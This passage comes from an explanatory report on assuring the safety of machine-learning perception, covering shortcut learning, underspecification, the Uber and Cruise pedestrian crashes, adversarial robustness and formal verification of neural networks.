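Developers soon made similar mistakes with COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines systems that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays but failed at new hospitals. Using explanation methods, which trace an output back to parts of the image, the researchers found that the systems relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease. They blamed the way developers had gathered the training data, which created almost ideal conditions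 for shortcuts. They also warned that testing at another hospital is not enough, because a shortcut may work there too.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcut learning a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19. The shortcuts included the patient's position and text printed on the image. More data did not necessarily help, but better data may. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one suspicious property, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

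A test that finds no problems covers only the properties that somebody thought to test. Prevention is limited in the same way, as the National Academies committee noted in 2025, because engineers can break up an accidental correlation in the training data only if they anticipate it. Methods that aim to learn only causal relationships often need controlled interventions, which may be hard to arrange in safety-critical settings.

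### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the pneumonia study, using the shortcut raised the network's test score. A good rule and a bad one can also score equally well on a test, in which case the network learns one or the other by chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently elsewhere.

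They illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.1 a day. Yet by the model's equations, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. Accuracy on the early data therefore cannot show which forecast is right.

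D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. Their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The small differences in ordinary test scores did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

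Two randomly chosen copies of the network gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the copies were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet, and two copies that are both wrong can still give different answers. Copies of a larger network, pre-trained on far more images, disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

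The medical results are closer to safety-critical use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics, again changing only the random starting values. Performance varied more between versions on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions had almost identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual frequency) on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type seemed to vary systematically between versions, but the researchers treated this result as exploratory.

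A car maker that trains its detector twice may get two detectors with the same score, only one of which copes with heavy rain. If the company looks only at the score, it cannot tell which is which, and it faces the same problem whenever it retrains. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests aimed at the behaviour that matters. Developers can compare results between groups such as adults and children, test on data collected under changed conditions, or alter a feature of an image that should not affect the output and check whether it does. Some of their results suggest that models can behave better under stress without losing ordinary accuracy, so the company may already have trained a detector that does both.

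Recent evidence from language models suggests the same conclusion, although it comes from public services and involves no physical danger. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight configurations, which differed in features such as the examples in the prompt and whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Their accuracy, judged against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the 1,199 questions with complete results received different labels from different configurations.

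Some of the variation occurs even when the configuration stays the same. When Yorke ran the same configuration five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The other configurations disagreed with that one on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. She made the repeat runs about five months later, so the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. Yorke varied the instructions to a trained model, while D'Amour and colleagues retrained the model itself, so the causes of the variation may differ.

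Yorke's study also shows how easily an average can mislead. Keeping only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised the accuracy of her standard configuration from 69.6% to 79.0%, without changing any answers. On 191 of those questions, the label all eight gave differed from the human coders' label, so agreement between systems built on the same model is weak evidence that they are right.

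### Performance at a new site

A hospital that buys a finished model needs to know how well the model works on its own patients. Epic, whose patient-record software is used across the United States, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

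At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. Staff had many false alarms and still could not assume that a patient without an alert was free of sepsis. The study does not isolate a cause. Differences in patients, record-keeping and the definition of sepsis can all lower a model's score, and a hospital would need to know which of these applied before it could fix the model.

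AI models often, but not always, perform poorly at new sites. The 2025 National Academies study reports that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from others, and that systems for pneumonia and retinal disease perform poorly with new hospitals or devices. But Zech and colleagues cite research on retinal images in which the AUC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. Even 0.889 is better than many models achieve at the sites where they were developed. A buyer cannot tell from the developer's average where in such a range their own hospital will fall, so they have to measure accuracy there.

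### The comparison with people

Radiologists misread scans and drivers overlook pedestrians, so defenders of learned systems can argue that these systems need only do better than the people they replace. The argument has merit because safety has never meant zero risk. If a flawed detector would halve the number of deaths, keeping it off the road until it is perfect would lead to more deaths.

Some medical studies support the reply. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* compared a model with a chest radiologist and found accuracies of 90% and 91.8%, with no statistically significant difference. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, a radiologist had originally marked 38 X-rays from patients with confirmed COVID-19 as normal, and a model flagged 17 of them. Given the work of DeGrave and colleagues, it also matters which features led a model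 to flag such images.

But comparing a model's average accuracy with a human's has the same weakness. In the CT study, the radiologist recognised every normal scan, while the model wrongly classified about one in seven of them as diseased. However, the model found 95% of ordinary pneumonia cases, compared with the radiologist's 88%. Which of them is safer depends on how often each kind of patient arrives, P(s), and the harm from each kind of mistake, H(s).

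A fair comparison measures the learned system's risk against that of people doing the same task in the same conditions. It must also account for shared errors, because cars running the same detector can all miss the same person in a wheelchair, while human drivers differ in what they miss. For driverless cars, this comparison needs records from the road, where serious crashes are rare for both people and machines.

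## Specifying the task and the operating conditions

Comparing a detector's risk with a human driver's, or with a fixed limit, requires first specifying the detector's task and operating conditions. Engineers can specify the operating conditions fairly well, but the task only partly.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

It is hard to define "pedestrian" completely for a self-driving car. The car must avoid people on foot, someone in a wheelchair, a mechanic lying beside a van and a cyclist pushing a bicycle, but it should not brake for a person on a poster. A team can keep settling such cases without ever finishing the list. Even with a perfect list, the team would still have to describe each of these people in pixels.

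Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They trace it to three causes: streets are complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people and other machines are too, and decisions pass from a driver who understood their context to software that does not.

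Developers turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify a task, so they tend to have no full specification to check the result against.

They can still write a partial one. Burton and Herd give it the form of a contract:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

M is the model, A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the sensors, and G for the guarantees about the output, for instance that the detector locates hazardous objects to within 20 cm. Because some errors always remain, the practical version only requires that

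P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion and the probability weights each input by how often the car will meet it, which nobody knows exactly.

### Three ways to miss a person

Suppose the detector misses a man pushing a bicycle. Any of three errors could be responsible:

- The specification omits the case. Nobody thought of people pushing bicycles, so nobody collected images of them or tested for them.
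- The data misrepresent it. The requirements mention such people, but the training images show too few of them, or annotators labelled them as bicycles.
- The model mislearns it. The data contain plenty of correctly labelled examples, but the network has come to rely on something else, such as a clear view of both legs.

If the fault is in the requirements, the team must write a new one. If it is in the data, they must collect or relabel images, and if it is in the model, they must change the training. To locate the fault, an investigator can check whether the requirements cover the case that failed, then whether the data includes it, and suspect the model if both do. These categories overlap, though, because a training set also acts as a specification, and Burton and Herd count gaps in the data as a kind of specification error.

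### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under that policy, a domain should cover the speed range, types of road, geographic area and environmental conditions. For a city taxi service, part of it might look like this:

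| Condition | Range | What the data must show |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped streets in one city, up to 50 km/h | Every district, at crossings and away from them |
| Light | Day, dusk, and night under street lamps | People against low sun and between lamps |
| Weather | Dry or rain, but no snow or fog | Wet lenses, reflections, umbrellas |
| People | Anyone who may be in the street | All ages, wheelchairs, people pushing things or lying down |

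The domain also determines what the detector must achieve. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 21 metres. If it can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 31 metres. If the domain includes rain, the detector must therefore find people 10 metres further away, where they appear smaller, and the data must contain enough people at that distance.

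The National Academies committee recommends starting from a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing, and specifying the amount and properties of the data for each scenario and each learned component. The amount of data grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four levels of light, three kinds of weather, six groups of people, three distances and three degrees of concealment make 648 combinations, which require 64,800 images at 100 each. Adding a condition with five values raises this to 324,000 images. A team has to decide which combinations are most relevant to harm, and even a full grid leaves out any condition the team forgot to list.

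To estimate how many images a scenario needs, developers train on increasing amounts of data and plot the accuracy as a learning curve. Suppose a detector's miss rate falls from 4% with 10,000 images to 2% with 40,000. If it keeps halving with each fourfold increase, reaching 0.1% takes 16 million images. At that point it may be cheaper to have other parts of the car handle the remaining misses. The committee describes the accuracy target as this kind of compromise.

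The labels need requirements too. Burton and Herd point out that annotators can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and the same mistakes in the test set would hide the resulting misses. They also ask whether the data come from places like those where the system will operate. To check the requirements, the National Academies committee suggests having several teams write them independently. Good agreement suggests that the requirements are valid, although teams with the same background may all forget the same thing.

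### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a software bug or a broken circuit. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part of it works as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It assumes that a system has limitations from the start and that a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, can expose them. Burton and Herd explain that this approach suits learned components well because their dangerous errors come mostly from the trained model itself. ISO 21448 also forms the basis of ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles.

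ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers make a known hazardous scenario safe by improving the system or by excluding the scenario from its use. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, testing and driving, and treat any they find in the same way, to leave as few as possible undiscovered. Nobody can count the ones that remain, because a scenario has to be identified before it can be counted.

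### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe was inside its operational design domain. Uber allowed testing on mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), in most weather and at any hour. The car was doing just under 45 mph on a dry, lit road on its test route. But according to the NTSB, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The specification therefore omitted a situation that was common in the domain Uber had defined.

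The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then tried to work out what she was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
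| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, but she was walking across it.

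The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away, and Uber's limits on automatic braking, 7 m/s² building up at 5 m/s³, allow a stop from that speed in about 42 metres. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. The design then relied on the human operator. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

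The clearest of the three errors is an omission from the specification. The rule that discarded her past positions was also a design decision, and the software followed it correctly. It is less certain why the perception system never settled on "pedestrian". The training data may have lacked examples of people pushing bicycles at night, or the model may have failed to learn from such examples. The sequence of labels is consistent with either explanation.

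Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a scene its engineers already knew, but if it is right, the sensors had provided enough information for the car to brake that early.

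### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

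The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report covers Cruise's dealings with the authorities and does not assess the safety of its cars. A technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, heavily redacted in places, accompanies it. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from both documents and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

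The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that they would hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's tracking of her became intermittent. Exponent calculated that braking when she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have avoided contact. The brake command came about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle.

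The taxi's next actions probably made her injuries much worse. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact and began to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The taxi had already stopped, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that it was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not detect this. It moved off again after a twentieth of a second, before any remote operator could intervene. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The taxi stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

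Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this accident too falls under ISO 21448. The specification was again at fault because it ignored collisions between other road users and let the car move after a collision without establishing where the pedestrian was. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles to change their behaviour after a collision supports the second point. According to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The loss of tracking was an error of data or of learning. Few street images show a person thrown across a lane, so a gap in the data is plausible, but the published findings do not establish which it was.

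Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' feelings about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also describes a more ordinary case that would have required much the same foresight, in which the woman sees the Nissan coming and runs back across the taxi's lane.

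### Hazards that nobody listed

Omissions like these may be unavoidable on public roads. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that engineers can hardly foresee every relevant condition when nobody constrains a machine's surroundings. A machine that meets its specification may therefore be unsafe in a case they missed. Engineers also make assumptions without noticing. An infrared camera used to detect workers, for example, depends on their body heat getting through their clothes.

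One response is to restrict the operating domain. A factory can tell its workers what to wear, and a warehouse can keep out unfamiliar vehicles. On city streets, an operator can easily restrict where, how fast and in what weather a vehicle drives, but these limits do not control what other people do. Uber's mapped routes, for example, could not stop people from crossing between junctions. A lower speed limit helps even in unforeseen cases because it reduces the harm whatever the cause, but it makes the service less useful.

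A second response is to have the system detect when it has left its domain. This cannot be enough by itself, because both cars were inside their domains, and the National Academies committee expects any system in an open world to encounter novel things even within its domain.

The committee therefore also requires developers to learn from operation by collecting data on each novelty, retraining the perception system and adapting the software that controls the car. Uber did something similar only after a woman had died, and Cruise only after another had been severely injured. Developers can learn some of the same lessons from near misses, with less harm, but only if somebody recognises them as warnings. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, and only five of them involved a collision.

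### Hazards of the whole system

The engineer Nancy Leveson starts instead with the states a system must never enter. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to an accident. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, including operators, companies and regulators, and high component reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, Uber's rule for discarding old positions worked reliably, but the system was still unsafe.

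This shortens the list. Nobody can name every way a person might end up under a car, but "the car moves while a person is under it" is a single hazard. Engineers can turn it into a design constraint that the car must not move off after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known.

Leveson's method checks four conditions to determine whether a system can enforce such a constraint. The controller, human or machine, needs a goal that includes the constraint, the ability to act on the system, the ability to observe its state, and an adequate model of the process it controls. Dobbe cites Leveson's observation that accidents often happen when this model does not match reality. In San Francisco, the taxi could act, since it had brakes and had already stopped, but its goal did not include the constraint. The car's body hid the woman from its laser sensors, although a camera showed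 her legs, and the software's model of the scene contained no person under the car.

A constraint still depends on perception if the car itself has to determine that nobody is there. Engineers can avoid this dependence by making the car wait after every detected collision until a person has checked. This would leave more taxis stationary in the road, a problem the public had already criticised Cruise for. Koopman still considers a brief wait for remote staff justified.

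## Robustness and mathematical proof

A detector that finds a person in an image should still find that person after a tiny change to the image. This requirement, called local robustness, is precise enough for mathematicians to prove that some networks meet it. It is more modest than a definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which nobody can give. Several researchers want to extend such proofs to whole systems and regard them as the best grounds for trusting AI.

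For a classifier f and an image x, local robustness at distance ε means that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. A colour image holds three brightness values for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, each value can rise or fall by up to 8 steps, which people hardly notice. For a pedestrian detector, the condition would be that it still draws a box around the person with enough confidence to trigger the brakes.

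The definition does not require f(x) to be correct, so a detector that misses a person in an image and in every similar image is still locally robust at that image.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail, such as an altered image of a school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trace the weakness to the large number of values in an image. They start with a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker who changes each input by ε, with the same sign as its weight, shifts the sum by ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed.

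A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift the sum by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only 0.017. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 here and about 1,700 for a one-megapixel colour image. This also explains why a network can work well with ordinary camera noise and still fail under attack.

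Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks respond to small changes in an image roughly as a weighted sum would. An attacker can find an effective change with the same calculation used in training, adjusting the image instead of the parameters to raise the loss instead of lowering it. An image's high dimension helps the attacker but doesn't make every classifier vulnerable, since the same changes rarely fool people. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute more of the vulnerability to the data, which contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

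The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images they classify correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, the most robust network it lists correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones at ε = 8/255. The best ordinary network correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered images.

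Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list ends with models from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, so the record may have changed slightly. The loss of accuracy is clearer. On average, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks score 7.6 points lower on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. A car maker that adopted this defence would gain protection against attacks that may never happen, but its cars might miss more pedestrians in ordinary driving.

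Robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on true robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack fails. AutoAttack itself lowered almost all the robustness figures originally published for earlier defences. Only a proof can cover every variant of an image, because at ε = 8/255 each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants, far too many to test.

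### A proof for a network with two neurons

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Consider a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the most common operation in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose safety requires y ≥ 0.

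The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest possible values at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest possible second term from the smallest possible first term gives y ≥ −1, which is true but too weak.

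The bound is weak because no input produces it. The first term is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

To get an exact answer, split the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU changes nothing, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
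- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so y ≥ 0. The first ReLU needs no split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative.

Within each case, the network contains only additions and multiplications by constants, which makes it easy to analyse. But every ReLU whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases. Ten such neurons give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, and a good method skips them, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

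Bound propagation reduces the number of splits. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and keeps track of how these depend on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. In the example, this gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This bound is halfway between the interval bound and the true minimum, and it required no split. If safety required only y ≥ −0.6, the proof would be finished. Because safety requires y ≥ 0, the program branches on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and computes new bounds for each half. In a larger network, the program drops every branch whose bound is already good enough and splits only the rest. The amount of computation then depends on how many successive splits the hardest branches need, and twenty can still produce about a million subproblems.

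### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Reluplex was one of the first programs to verify networks built for a real safety task. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and postponed splitting neurons into cases as long as possible. Katz and colleagues applied it to an experimental version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which had 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. They checked ten properties, including that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

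Each check took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report progress since then in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition used 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three programs settled all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding inputs that made the network violate it in the other 47.

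The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied widely across network types.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
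| Simplified YOLO object detector | not stated | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of parameters. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel vary, which leaves few neurons uncertain. The transformers are tiny, but they use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs are. Organisers and contributors choose the queries and often leave out easy ones, so the 94% does not predict how often verification would succeed on a company's own network.

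The YOLO queries come closest to the pedestrian detector. For every permitted change to an image, at least one box must still identify the same object with enough confidence. However, the benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network, and the images measure only 52 × 52 pixels. A car's camera produces hundreds of times as many.

Proofs are also much harder to obtain than good results under attack. One contributor trained two CIFAR-10 networks with methods designed to make proofs easier, and verified them at ε = 8/255. The better one classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly and was provably correct under every permitted change on 35.49%. The network at the top of Bunzel's list scored 93.6% and 75.28%, but the second figure shows only that known attacks failed on those images. The verified network and the top-listed one differ in size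 and training, so the gap is not due only to the requirement for proof, but it does show how much accuracy a buyer who insisted on a proof would currently have to give up.

Verifiers can be wrong. Judges found one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. Some of these involved missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. On the transformers, a program called ACT claimed to prove all 200 queries, while the winner proved 123. The contributors had removed images with known adversarial examples, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues set the long-term goal of having every verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check.

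### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large to analyse from the inside, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a statistical method. They add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each, and take the most frequent answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer has a probability p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

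R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. The method works because the clouds of noise around two similar images largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much between them. With σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is 0.58.

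Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that an unrepresentative sample would make the estimate, and hence the certificate, wrong. A correct certificate rules out every attack within the radius, so the 0.1% is not the share of attacks that succeed. On ImageNet, whose images are far larger than those in CIFAR-10, the researchers certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

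The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it weakens as images get larger. A change of 0.58 amounts to 2.7 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but less than a tenth of a step when spread over a one-megapixel colour image.

The sampling is also slow. A car that processes ten images a second would need to run the network a million times per second to take 100,000 samples of each image. With only 100 samples, a unanimous vote supports a p of about 0.933 at the same error rate, which gives a radius of 0.375 when σ = 0.25.

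### Guaranteed safe AI

Local robustness concerns one component and one kind of disturbance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about the effects of whole AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
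- A verifier produces a certificate, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. For a driverless car, the world model would describe how vehicles brake, how people move and how a street scene becomes a camera image. The specification might limit the probability of hitting a person to 10⁻⁹ per hour. These parts fit the working definition of trustworthiness closely, since the world model describes the conditions C, the specification sets the task and the risk level r, and the certificate provides the evidence.

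The argument for mathematical proof is that the alternatives are weaker. A proof covers every input in a set, including those an attacker might look for later, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A regulator can also check a certificate without trusting the company that produced it. Proof also answers the problem of the oracle, whose record was perfect for no known reason, by giving a reason to expect the behaviour to continue.

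Such a proof, however, justifies letting a car onto the road only if the set of inputs includes what the car will encounter, somebody can state the property that matters, the world model is accurate enough, and the verifier can handle the system. Critics have disputed all four assumptions.

### Snow and other large changes

Snow changes an image by far more than eight brightness steps per value, and a picture of a scooter with a new design is not a slightly altered copy of any image in the data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that robustness around individual inputs is no evidence that the whole system is robust. The National Academies committee makes the related point that simple image disturbances often cannot describe changes such as the weather.

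The committee sees a possible answer in generative models, which are networks that produce images. Developers train a generator G to turn a clear image x into a changed one, G(x, z), where a few numbers z control the kind and strength of the change. They then join the generator to the classifier and prove that

for every z in a chosen range: f(G(x, z)) = f(x)

This allows large changes to the pixels while keeping the number of variables small. The 2026 competition included 72 queries of this type, of which α,β-CROWN proved 64 and refuted eight. However, the images were handwritten digits and the learned change was a slant, which is very different from snow on a street.

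Another set of queries used generated camera images of a vehicle ahead, with one input for its distance and four for variations in the scene. The task was to prove or disprove that a second network's estimate of the distance would stay close to the true distance. The winner proved this in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

In both examples, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator draws snow without the clumps that stick to a lens, the proof doesn't cover images with those clumps, so developers still need real images to test the generator. The method also doesn't cover new kinds of object unless someone includes them.

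Robustness is difficult to prove even for simple physical changes. In a test with indoor scenes, the winner proved 93 of 100 queries about a moving camera, but the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

### Stating the property

Nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian, so a verifier cannot prove that a detector finds every one. Local robustness avoids this problem by using the label of one known image, but the new images a vehicle captures while driving have no labels. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision algorithms may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They are more hopeful about other learned components, such as those that plan a route, because engineers can state their requirements in terms of positions and speeds.

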